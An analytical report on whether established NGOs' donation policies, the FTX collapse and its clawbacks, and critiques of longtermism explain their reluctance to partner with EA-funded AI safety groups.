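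Demand Progress has worked with both AI ethics and AI safety groups more easily than most. It belongs to the People's AI Action Plan with AI Now and DAIR, and it signed the declaration with ControlAI and Pause AI. Its AI policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, wrote in a biography for the New Orleans meeting that Demand Progress regards everyone worried about AI as being on the same side, whatever their reason, and considers the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" counterproductive for both. An organisation that wants to block a bill in Congress benefits more from having 130 signatures than from having the signatories agree on why the bill is bad.

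## What NGO donation policies forbid and which grants NGOs accept

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Greenpeace and the main digital rights groups have published rules or statements on whose money they take, and none of them mentions effective altruism (EA), Good Ventures or FLI. Most restrict money from governments and companies but treat grants from private foundations, which is how EA money usually arrives, as ordinary income. Several also let the NGO refuse a donor whose reputation could harm it. An NGO could therefore cite its policy to turn down an EA grant, but the policy would rarely require it to do so.

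### Which donors the policies exclude

Greenpeace excludes the most types of donor. According to Greenpeace's *Our values*, it takes no money from governments, companies, political parties or intergovernmental bodies, and relies on individual gifts and foundation grants. Its staff screen large private gifts and refuse or return any that could compromise its independence or distract it from its campaign priorities.

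Human rights organisations are especially wary of money from governments, which they spend much of their time investigating. Human Rights Watch's *Financials* rules out government money, even when it comes through an official's relative or a foundation. Amnesty International's *Global Fundraising Policy* (2016) allows government money only for human rights education. It also rules out any source linked to human rights violations and requires that individuals remain Amnesty's main source of income.

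Access Now, a global digital rights group that runs a security helpline, turns down US government money because of the risk to the people it supports. It does accept money from development agencies, which supplied 53% of its income between 2010 and 2021. Foundations supplied 27% and companies 17%, according to Access Now's *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*.

Digital rights and AI research groups differ on whether to accept corporate money. The AI Now Institute takes none, including from the technology companies it studies. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, lets companies provide up to 30% of its yearly budget. EDRi's *Fundraising Policy* also limits each corporate gift to 7.5% of the previous year's income, though the board can make exceptions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation excludes no category of donor and decides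 case by case. DAIR's *How we are supported* names the foundations that paid for its launch and lists no excluded donors.

| Organisation | Barred or limited | Who decides | Foundations and wealthy individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Sources linked to human rights violations; government money, except for human rights education | National director up to €400,000, Secretary General above that | Allowed; screened above €10,000 a year |
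| Human Rights Watch (2012 rules) | Governments; companies it is investigating, and their competitors | Business and human rights director | Allowed, unless they own or run a barred company |
| Greenpeace | Governments, companies, political parties, intergovernmental bodies | Not stated | Allowed; large gifts screened |
| EFF | No category | Executive director | Allowed, case by case |
| Access Now | US government; money that endangers its partners, independence or reputation | Not stated | Allowed on the same conditions |
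| EDRi | Companies, above 30% of budget | Board, for exceptions | Allowed, with no cap |
| AI Now | Companies | Not stated | Foundations allowed; individuals not mentioned |
| DAIR | No published exclusion | Not stated | Both accepted |

A ban on company money excludes little of the wealth made in technology, because that wealth usually reaches NGOs through foundations. AI Now's rule bars donations from Meta but not grants from a Meta co-founder's foundation.

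In Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, an interviewer asked Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR after Google dismissed her, how an institute that wants to be free of the technology industry copes when technology executives support or lead most philanthropies. Gebru replied that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted, and that it hoped to find other sources of income so that losing one would not matter much. She said DAIR did not want to "start catering to a specific group of funders", but did not name any funder it would refuse.

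### How screening could exclude an EA donor

A foundation that falls into no forbidden category can still fail an individual check. Amnesty International has the most detailed process, set out in its *Global Fundraising Guidelines* (2018). Staff screen every company and government donor, and any foundation or individual that gives more than €10,000 in a year. They look for links to abuse, or for values and goals incompatible with Amnesty's mission, and begin with a web search that pairs the donor's name with "amnesty", "human rights" and "criticism".

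Amnesty's fuller screening uses three lists. One covers serious harms, such as exploiting workers or supplying surveillance technology that security forces have used in abuses. Another covers activities that could embarrass Amnesty, such as tobacco, gambling and aggressive tax avoidance, and flags any donor Amnesty has criticised in a report. The third covers associations, including strong links to a company that has contributed to human rights abuses.

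Good Ventures would probably pass most of these checks. None of the lists includes funding research on extinction risk, and it would be hard to argue that preventing human extinction is incompatible with protecting human rights. The bigger obstacle is Facebook, whose shares began Moskovitz's fortune. In 2022 Amnesty accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of contributing to the atrocities that Myanmar's army committed against the Rohingya in 2017. A fair screener would take into account that Moskovitz had left the company in 2008.

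Amnesty tells its staff that ethics and values "cannot be the decisive factors" in refusing a gift. Staff must also consider where the money came from and what conditions are attached, then weigh the harm the gift could do against its benefit. If Amnesty did refuse Good Ventures under these rules, the most likely reason would be that Moskovitz's money came from Facebook. The same objection would apply to a donor with a Facebook fortune and no ties to effective altruism.

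Human Rights Watch has a narrower test. Its *Policies and Guidelines on Donations* (2012) forbids donations from any company that is a focus of its current work, and from that company's direct competitors. The ban extends to the company's owners, directors and officers, and to anyone with at least 10% of its shares. Moskovitz already held less than 10% of Facebook when it listed in 2012, so the shareholding rule would not exclude him.

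The competitor rule could also exclude donors from AI companies that Human Rights Watch is not investigating. If it were investigating Google's AI products, it could treat OpenAI and Anthropic as direct competitors and refuse gifts from their directors and officers. An Anthropic engineer with a small stake in the company could still give. Human Rights Watch adopted another fundraising policy in December 2020, so its current rules may differ.

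Human Rights Watch and Access Now also reserve the right to refuse money that could damage their reputations. Access Now adds that it will not take funding that jeopardises its relationship with its partners or the communities it supports. This condition could rule out EA money if partners objected to it, even if Access Now itself did not. In a close-knit field, a few organisations hostile to EA could influence which funding their partners accept.

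Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of technology, has the policy that comes closest to covering EA money. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) rules out donors whose reputation or actions "clearly run counter to our values". Staff consider a donor's ethics, its visible commitment to diversity and the other groups it supports. An institute that disliked campaigns about extinction could therefore treat Coefficient's grants to those campaigns as a reason to refuse its money. However, Data & Society doesn't name any donor it has refused, and it has been somewhat flexible about technology money. It began in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft and took its last Microsoft grant in 2017, before it introduced the policy in January 2020.

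Any refusals under such clauses may never become public. EFF says it has declined support when a relationship with the donor would have undermined its values, and that it keeps rejected offers confidential to protect donors' privacy. If EFF had turned down Good Ventures, outsiders would probably not know.

### Whom an NGO may sign with

These policies apply to money the NGO itself receives, so they directly control only the last of the four steps of partnership, accepting a grant.

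Amnesty's guidelines contain one clause about a partner's income. It applies when Amnesty joins an association with other organisations and they can obtain government funding for it. Such funding is generally acceptable if Amnesty does not have sole control of it and it pays for human rights education, but staff should seek approval first. The guidelines have no equivalent clause for partners' private funding, such as money from a billionaire's foundation or a cryptocurrency endowment.

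Other internal rules could still delay a signature. Amnesty's national sections must have a system for approving any use of its name or logo by outsiders, and the guidelines call for great care when the purpose is promotional. Staff are also supposed to consider how stakeholders, including other NGOs, might react to fundraising decisions. A careful official could weigh Amnesty's reputation in the same way before signing a joint letter, but no donation rule would require it.

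Digital Rights Watch, an Australian group, comes closest to combining decisions about funding and partnerships. Its *Donations Policy* gives the board the final say over grants, donations and partnerships. That clause doesn't specify which partners are acceptable. The board may well consider who funds a prospective partner, but it could also decide that those funders don't matter.

AI safety groups can be stricter about corporate donations than the NGOs they might partner with. Encode refuses money from companies, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies, while EDRi and Access Now both accept corporate donations.

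### Cryptocurrency gifts

Several established organisations have publicly stopped taking cryptocurrency, the form in which FLI received its endowment. Greenpeace USA had accepted Bitcoin since 2014, through a processor that could convert it into dollars immediately. *Greenpeace will no longer accept Bitcoin* (Morris, 2021) reported that it stopped in May 2021. Its media director, Travis Nichols, said the policy had become untenable as the amount of energy needed to run Bitcoin became clearer. He added that Greenpeace USA had never received many such gifts, so the decision cost it little money.

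Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, changed its donation policy under public pressure. It asked for cryptocurrency donations in a tweet on 27 December 2021, but people online and its own staff objected, and it suspended the donations on 6 January. In April it announced a compromise in *Reporting Back on Mozilla’s Cryptocurrency Donation Policy* (Mozilla Foundation, 2022). It would refuse "proof-of-work" currencies such as Bitcoin, which use a lot of electricity because computers compete to solve puzzles. It would still accept "proof-of-stake" currencies, which need far less energy and have users put up their own coins as collateral.

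The compromise lasted less than three months. Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Cryptocurrency Donations* (2022) records that Mozilla's payment company could not separate the two types of cryptocurrency and that prices had become more volatile. In June 2022 Mozilla therefore stopped accepting any cryptocurrency until further notice.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had stopped accepting cryptocurrency donations a month earlier, after about 70% of the volunteer editors who voted asked it to. Fortune (2022) grouped its decision with Mozilla's and Tesla's, which were both made for environmental reasons. The editors' proposal also warned that taking cryptocurrency could look like endorsing it and harm the foundation's reputation.

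The reasons were therefore mainly environmental, though Wikimedia also had some concern about its reputation and Mozilla had some practical trouble. All three organisations acted before FTX failed, and none gave effective altruism as a reason. It is unclear whether all three still refuse such gifts, but the environmental case against Ethereum, a major currency that Buterin co-founded, has weakened since it switched to proof of stake in September 2022. Mozilla's page had estimated that the switch would cut Ethereum's energy use by 99%, and Mozilla's April rule would have allowed gifts in Ethereum afterwards.

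EFF still accepts cryptocurrency donations and aims to sell them within three business days, so that it has no financial stake in the price.

These policies would not have stopped an NGO from taking FLI's money. They cover gifts made in cryptocurrency, and FLI sold Buterin's tokens years ago, so its grants arrive as ordinary money. Greenpeace USA was also willing to campaign with a cryptocurrency billionaire's money when it agreed with the aim. It stopped accepting Bitcoin in 2021, but in 2022 it helped lead a campaign to make Bitcoin less polluting, to which Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, pledged $5 million. Critics pointed out that Ripple competes with Bitcoin.

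### Grants that established NGOs have taken

The ACLU has accepted EA-linked money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for its work on criminal justice. Open Philanthropy supported that cause for several years before moving the programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, in 2021. The ACLU does not appear to have returned the money or faced a campaign to return it, so a standing objection to Good Ventures is unlikely to explain its absence from the Pro-Human AI Declaration. But the grants came before the FTX collapse and had nothing to do with AI. An organisation might gladly take a foundation's money for prison reform and still hesitate to take it for work on superintelligence.

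Digital rights groups have long relied on other technology fortunes. EDRi's *Funding* lists Luminate, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam established, among its 2025 supporters, along with the Ford and MacArthur foundations and Open Society Foundations. Its corporate donors that year included Mozilla, DuckDuckGo and Vodafone Germany. DAIR's founding donors included the Kapor Center, whose money comes from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records a further $800,000 grant to DAIR in 2025. These groups evidently accept a founder's technology wealth when it comes through a foundation whose priorities they share.

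Some funders, too, will support a group that also takes money from EA-linked donors. Encode's supporters include FLI and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, but also the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan set up. However, Encode is a young group that now works largely on AI safety, so its example is little evidence of whether an older human rights organisation would take an FLI grant.

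Human Rights Watch provides the clearest case of an established NGO returning a large gift, though the gift had no connection to effective altruism. In 2012 it accepted money from Mohamed Bin Issa Al Jaber, a Saudi businessman whose company it had criticised over the treatment of workers. Human Rights Watch had reported that managers at the company were up to six months behind with wages, according to The Intercept's *Human Rights Watch Took Money From Saudi Businessman* (2020). NGO Monitor, a persistent critic of the organisation, puts the gift at $470,000 in *Human Rights Watch (HRW)*.

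Human Rights Watch (2020) announced that it had returned the whole sum. It said the gift was made on condition that none of it support work on LGBT rights in the Middle East and North Africa, and called accepting it "deeply regrettable". The donor later denied there had been any such condition. Human Rights Watch also said it had believed the labour problems were resolved when it took the money. It ordered an independent investigation and banned gifts whose conditions exclude particular social groups or fundamental rights.

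In this case, Human Rights Watch objected to the donor's treatment of workers and to the condition on the gift. An unrestricted grant from Good Ventures would raise neither problem. Human Rights Watch's written rules failed to prevent the mistake, and it kept the money for about eight years. How an NGO interprets its policy, and how much publicity a gift attracts, can matter more than the policy's wording. Some organisations returned money from FTX, but more because of fraud and bankruptcy law than any donation policy.

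### What European digital rights groups live on

An NGO's willingness to refuse a donor also depends on what other money it can get. The best evidence for Europe is now more than three years old. *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) reports what grantees of the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 14 foundations, told the fund about their finances in February 2023. The fund was then supporting 30 organisations but did not state how many replied. Participation was voluntary, and grantees could answer in any form, which made the answers hard to compare.

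The grantees had little secure funding. Two-thirds received support from at least one of the fund's partner foundations in addition to the fund's grant. They depended particularly on Open Society Foundations, the Bosch foundation and Luminate for core funding, meaning money for salaries and running costs that isn't tied to a project. Many expected to cut back or stop their AI work if the fund did not renew its support. Together they named 41 philanthropic funders, and only one reported taking corporate donations.

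The fund did not report asking grantees whether they would refuse EA money, so the survey cannot measure how common such refusals are. Its findings could support predictions of either acceptance or refusal. Organisations that struggle to pay salaries have a strong reason to accept any respectable grant. But they also depend on a small circle of existing funders, and may avoid a new donor those funders dislike.

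The fund gave them some reason for caution. In its report, it criticised the "flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism" and complained that policymakers would mistake FLI's views for those of civil society as a whole. It also described FLI as largely funded by Musk's foundation, although Buterin was by then its main donor. The European Union's transparency register listed the Musk Foundation as FLI's main funder at the time, which may explain the error. Grantees who read the report would have learned that one of their funders distrusted FLI, partly because it greatly overestimated Musk's importance as a donor.

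Established NGOs in the United States now have a large alternative to effective altruism funding. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a programme to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people and communities. Its priorities include democracy, education, culture, work and security, which suit unions and civil rights groups much better than technical alignment research does. Its planned spending averages $100 million a year, far less than Coefficient spends on AI, though Coefficient's biggest AI grants go to research organisations.

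With Humanity AI available, an NGO can avoid EA donors without giving up much, and may never need to decide whether it objects to them. A civil rights group that applies to MacArthur and not Coefficient could be choosing the funder that knows its work. The Omidyar Network helps fund Humanity AI and also sits with FLI on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, so an NGO that takes Humanity AI's money to keep its distance from AI safety groups still has a funder that works with them.

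## How the FTX collapse could harm a partner

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, bankruptcy law forced dozens of charities, including some that work on AI safety, to return gifts that their donation policies had allowed them to accept. An established NGO that had only signed a letter with one of these charities ran almost no legal risk, but it could still have worried about its reputation, and that worry may outlast the court cases.

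### What failed, and how close effective altruism was to it

Customers used FTX to buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, which Caroline Ellison ran. FTX collapsed when it emerged that billions of dollars of customers' money had secretly gone to Alameda (Derschowitz, 2026, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*). Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison and Ellison to two (Piancey, 2026, *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*). Two other executives avoided prison.

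Bankman-Fried was a rich donor to effective altruism (EA) who also had close ties to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. The two had lunch in 2012, and MacAskill became his moral adviser. Ten years later MacAskill helped to run the FTX Future Fund. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) opens its case against the movement with Bankman-Fried. Torres is one of EA's harshest critics, but these links are well documented, and they help to explain why the scandal became so firmly associated with EA.

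By mid-June 2022, less than four months after it opened, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. That was less than the fund gave to protection against pandemics and other catastrophes (about $30 million) or to building up effective altruism itself (about $34 million). The 41 largest awards made up $109 million of the total, while the 119 awards of under $50,000 came to only about $2 million.

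*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* repeats a much larger figure, a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, a company, and the other organisations shared roughly $30 million. The total is therefore many times what FTX gave to AI safety charities.

### How a clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets become an estate, whose managers must use them to repay the people the company owes. A clawback is the estate's legal demand that recipients return money the company paid out before it failed. Without clawbacks, a failing company could give its assets away and leave its customers with nothing.

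Within days of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the process to anxious grantees in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The process works roughly as follows.

1. The company files for bankruptcy, and the date of filing fixes how far back the estate can look. FTX and its affiliates, 134 entities in all, filed in Delaware on 11 November 2022.
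2. The estate's lawyers go through earlier payments and choose which to challenge. "Preference" claims reach back 90 days, in this case to about 11 August 2022. "Fraudulent transfer" claims reach back two years.
3. The lawyers contact the recipients, who can pay, negotiate or refuse.
4. If a recipient refuses, the estate has to sue, and the recipient can defend itself in court.
5. Whatever the estate recovers goes to the creditors.

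The two-year period in govinfo's *Fraudulent transfers and obligations* covers every grant the Future Fund made. The term "fraudulent transfer" sounds worse for the recipient than it is. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* describes two types. To prove actual fraud, the estate needs clear and convincing evidence that the company meant to cheat its creditors. Constructive fraud doesn't require intent, but the estate must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the company was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value for its money.

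Charities do badly under the second test because a donor gets little in return that it could use to pay its debts. Some readers of the counsel's post discussed whether the good reputation FTX gained from its giving might count as value. One objected that a grantee's charitable work would do nothing to restore FTX's finances, which is what a bankruptcy court cares about. A charity can therefore have to repay a grant even if it did nothing wrong and has spent all the money on good works.

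The 90-day claims were less certain. The counsel expected the estate to ask recent recipients for their money back, while one reader reported hearing from lawyers that such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grants. Both could be right, since the estate could easily send a demand letter even if its claim were weak.

The estate can also recover money from organisations that FTX did not pay directly. Under the statute reproduced by FindLaw, it can recover from the first recipient, anyone for whose benefit FTX made the payment, and anyone who later received the money from the first recipient.

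GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through the New Venture Fund, an American charity, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The FTX estate later proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024 from its own unrestricted funds, which protected the charities it had passed the money to from claims against them.

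### What recipients gave back

FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and the estate's lawyers pursued the biggest first. *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the court-appointed examiner's finding that the lawyers had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. The lawyers decided that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. This did little to reassure small recipients, many of whom had already received letters about grants of under $50,000.

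Effective Ventures made one of the largest repayments. It was then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects. Its British and American charities paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022 (Robinson, 2023, *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*). *habryka's quick takes* quotes Britain's Charity Commission as putting the British charity's share at about $4.2 million, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one.

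Several Effective Ventures projects shared one legal entity, so a person who gave to a careers charity might have ended up paying for a grant to something else. Robinson responded that all of the settlement money had come originally from FTX or from donors who supported this use. Effective Ventures then decided to make its projects independent organisations, partly because FTX's collapse had made the drawbacks of centralisation much more obvious.

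Other recipients got different terms.

| Recipient | Received from FTX | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Returned all of it |
| BERI, which supports research on existential risk | Amount not given | Returned all of it |
| Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong | About $4.2 million | Returned about $1.7 million |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through the New Venture Fund | Returned $625,000 |
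| Manifund, which funds AI safety and other projects | $500,000 | Still in court in September 2026 |

The BERI entry comes from *BERI returns all FTX funds*, and the Lightcone entry comes from Austin Chen, who runs Manifund. Chen thought Lightcone might have spent about another $600,000 on legal fees.

The Center for AI Safety matters most for partnerships, because it campaigns and has worked with established organisations. On 25 October 2023 FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for a subpoena concerning at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to the center in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the estate wanted details of the payments and any contracts. A subpoena doesn't imply wrongdoing, but $6.5 million was about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy granted the center across 2022 and 2023. An NGO planning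 a joint campaign with the center had reason to ask whether it could afford to give the money back.

Most recipients are no longer at risk of a new claim from the FTX estate. The estate had until November 2024 to file one, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A recipient should be safe unless the estate had sued it by then or it had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend it. Recipients outside the United States may be exposed for longer. One in New Zealand was waiting for a six-year limit to pass, though its grant was probably too small for the estate to pursue.

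Manifund's case suggests that organisations closely related to a defendant should be more careful about relying on the deadline. Piancey reports that the estate sued Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company Chen co-founded, for $508,000 in 2024. It added the charity now called Manifund to the suit in July 2025, eight months after the deadline, and now demands at least $1,508,000. Some of the increase may be seed funding that the Future Fund also gave the company.

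### Whether a co-signer was ever exposed

The FTX estate could recover money from anyone FTX had paid, anyone who later received a share of such a payment, and anyone on whose behalf FTX had paid someone else. An NGO that signed a statement with the Center for AI Safety but took no money from it was in none of these groups.

Courts have read those categories strictly. Patterson Belknap's *Case Summaries* describes a case in which a bankruptcy trustee sued two law firms for receiving proceeds of a fraudulent transfer. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled for the firms because a defendant must fall within one of the statute's categories. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Delaware, which is in a different circuit, but a co-signer who received no money would have had a much easier case than the law firms, which had been paid.

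FTX's customers brought separate claims, which reached further than the estate's. In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay them $54 million and the accountants Prager Metis almost $11.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). The former basketball player Udonis Haslem, an alleged promoter of FTX, agreed to pay $420,000. These defendants had worked for FTX or allegedly promoted it, which an NGO does not do by endorsing a statement about extinction risk.

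Closer forms of partnership carried more risk. In a joint campaign, an NGO that paid only its own costs was as safe as a co-signer, but if the AI safety group paid for its staff or advertising, the NGO could have become a later recipient of FTX money. A standing coalition raised the same problem if it had a shared bank account or was hosted by a charity that had taken FTX grants. Accepting a grant from a group that FTX had funded was the riskiest of all, and GiveWell's experience shows that a recipient could face a demand for repayment even when the money had come through another charity.

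An NGO could reduce these risks by asking an ally whether it had taken FTX money, whether it had settled and whether any of the money would reach the joint project. Buterin's gift to FLI predates the Future Fund, so the gift raised no such questions for an NGO signing an FLI letter.

### How blame could reach a partner

Reputational spillover is harm to one organisation's standing caused by its association with another. Unlike a legal claim, it isn't limited to certain defendants or by a deadline. For a human rights organisation to be blamed over FTX because it signed a letter with an AI safety group, someone has to connect Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, effective altruism to the group, and the group to the NGO. Each connection can be challenged, since the group may never have taken FTX money and the NGO may have no interest in effective altruism. But the NGO's members, staff and existing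 donors may never look into these connections. A headline naming both FTX and the NGO could be enough to make a director cautious, and the director can avoid having to discuss the matter by not signing.

How much blame is fair depends on what the movement's leaders knew. Effective Ventures commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Robinson reported that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders must rely on its summary. The finding also leaves open whether the movement's leaders ignored signs that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, and Robinson accepted that knowledge of crimes was not the only concern.

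A group can deal with part of the problem by returning the money. One reader of BERI's announcement called its full repayment right both ethically and strategically. Repayment makes strategic sense because FTX's customers were the victims, and critics can easily attack a charity that keeps their money. It does less to ease the suspicion that a movement which admired Bankman-Fried had bad judgement.

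The Center for AI Safety is a rough test of how far such worries deterred partners. The FTX estate's request for a subpoena was already public when the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, and the bill's opponents had good reason to look for embarrassing facts about its sponsors. The established organisations that backed the bill either didn't know about the FTX money or didn't think it mattered enough to stay away.

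### The Ellison hiring

On 11 September 2026 Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison. She had started a trial there in July and worked with its users under the pseudonym "Carol". In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Chen argued that Ellison had admitted her faults, helped to repay creditors and served her sentence, and that Manifund needed her skills. He wrote that he felt a "keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had paid for the retreat that drew him into effective altruism. He also expected that some users, donors and partners might be "skittish".

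Many of the angriest objections came from people sympathetic to the movement. In a comment on the announcement, Cate Hall predicted damage to "all sorts of EA orgs" as well as to Manifund. Robinson, speaking for the Centre for Effective Altruism, said Ellison had not done enough to regain the community's trust. Toon (2026) reports in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that the Centre will stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future. Chen wondered publicly whether the hire would force Manifund to close.

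The Centre openly ended cooperation with an ally because of FTX. Established NGOs have less reason to be loyal, so some have probably made the same calculation. Manifund had taken Future Fund money in 2022, and the estate had been suing over it since 2024, but the Centre withdrew its platform only after Manifund chose to hire an FTX executive. It had evidently tolerated the old money and even the lawsuit until Manifund made a new decision that showed poor judgement. An outside partner who reasoned the same way would care less about a group's grant history than about what the group might do next.

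Chen has considered giving Manifund a large personal donation to help settle the lawsuit. The charity had only about $400,000 in unrestricted assets, less than the estate's original claim. He wrote that part of his worry was that most people would still not want to collaborate with Manifund even if it returned everything. He also pointed out that Manifund had two full-time staff and moved about $10 million in a year when the whole EA movement moved at least $1 billion. He is right that Manifund was small, but critics of EA could still use a small organisation to make their case.

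Jacobin put Ellison's photograph at the top of its November attack on the movement's spending and mentioned the hire in the caption, although its main complaint was that EA money circulates among EA organisations. In October, The New Republic, another progressive magazine, had published *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), which presents EA as a justification for a Silicon Valley oligarchy. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) is closer to the NGO world, since Scharpf founded the non-profit Sustainable Health Enterprises. Fortune illustrated that essay with a picture of Bankman-Fried, four years after FTX failed. All three pieces are critics' essays, so they are weak evidence of what an NGO would do.

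The movement's leaders describe a recovery. Robinson told AFP in November, in the interview that eNCA carried, "We're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at an EA conference in New York the previous month. High attendance is good evidence of morale among people who like effective altruism, but much weaker evidence of what a union or a human rights organisation thinks of it. The Trump administration's attacks on the movement that autumn also make it harder to tell how much of the public attention still comes from FTX.

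Netflix has turned the FTX collapse into an eight-part drama, *The Altruists*, named after the effective altruism movement rather than the exchange. The unions and consumer groups on the May 2026 list of the Pro-Human AI Declaration signed months before the series and the Manifund announcement, so their signatures can't show whether either would have changed their minds.

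## Funding read as a sign of a longtermist agenda

An NGO unconcerned about FTX might still object to what EA donors want their money to achieve. On this view, a grant to an AI safety group is meant to advance longtermism, and an NGO that signs the group's letter helps spread that philosophy. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, has published the fullest version of this objection by an established NGO. Its criticism focuses far more on the philosophy than on the donors.

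### AlgorithmWatch's case against longtermism

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously and rejects artificial general intelligence only "as the sole focus" of debate. They share effective altruists' wish for evidence and longtermists' concern for the future, but think both schools misapply these ideas to AI.

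Part of their complaint is about technological determinism, the belief that a technology will arrive whatever people decide. They argue that writers on AGI start by guessing that someone might build it and end by treating it as a fact that policy must work around. Their examples include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue that current trends would have to all but stop for life to go on as usual. People who accept such claims ask how to align superintelligence with human values and stop asking which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what limits.

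This criticism fits researchers who take superintelligence for granted and work on making it safe, but it fits campaigners badly, because people who ask for a ban on something don't consider it unstoppable. Loi and colleagues cite an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of pessimistic determinism, but Yudkowsky has long advocated halting AI development, and the essay's title calls on people to "shut it all down". Their description of AGI as speculative also soon became outdated, since a year later OpenAI's president thought that one of the company's models might already be AGI.

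### The arithmetic, and whether the worry needs it

Loi and colleagues object on mathematical grounds to how longtermists use expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They argue that on this calculation, even a 1% chance of affecting a practically infinite number of future people will outweigh anything that affects only the present.

Suppose a government can pay for one of two programmes. One would certainly save a million people. The other has a 1% chance of preventing an extinction that would eliminate 10 trillion future lives. The second programme would save 100 billion lives in expectation, 100,000 times as many as the first. It would still save more in expectation if its chance of success were only slightly above one in ten million. Assuming ten times as many future people would lower that threshold to one in a hundred million. However large the present benefit,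 some future population is large enough to outweigh it. A human rights organisation therefore has reason to resist this method, which could justify neglecting any abuse happening today.

But a person can worry about AI catastrophe without counting future people. The table compares counting only people alive now with counting future people too, assuming 8 billion are alive now and 10 trillion might follow.

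| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 1 trillion |
| 1% | 80 million | 100 billion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 1 billion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 million |

If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths among people now alive are roughly as many as the Second World War caused. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save 8 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. If the risk were one in a million, the same programme would save 800, and a donor who cared only about the present would do better to buy malaria nets. Longtermism therefore matters most to people who think the risk is tiny. Those who put it at 1% or more can support work to reduce it without being longtermists, provided they expect the disaster within the lifetimes of people now alive and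 think something can be done about it. The environmental group Food & Water Watch, for example, based its petition for a ban on a figure above 10%.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a Nature editorial that called for less talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", defends continued attention to extinction risk. Its title refers to a rule that many people apply to ordinary safety decisions: the worse the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. That rule doesn't require anyone to value people who do not yet exist.

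Many experts also expect serious harm soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study with 272 experts. When asked which three kinds of AI risk most concerned them for 2025–2030, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. These risks affect people alive today, but the answers don't measure the chance of extinction, and the experts were far from agreeing.

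Loi and colleagues have another objection, which applies to both columns of the table. Expected value works best with probabilities that come from repeated trials, such as coin tosses, but estimates of AI risk come from expert opinions about something that has never happened. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats 1% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the true figure is low, though, and governments have to make decisions about nuclear war with no better data.

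Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers that build up through several steps. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against a threat to human survival. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI. That comparison is itself a subjective judgement of probability. They accept that the suspected bias needs empirical research.

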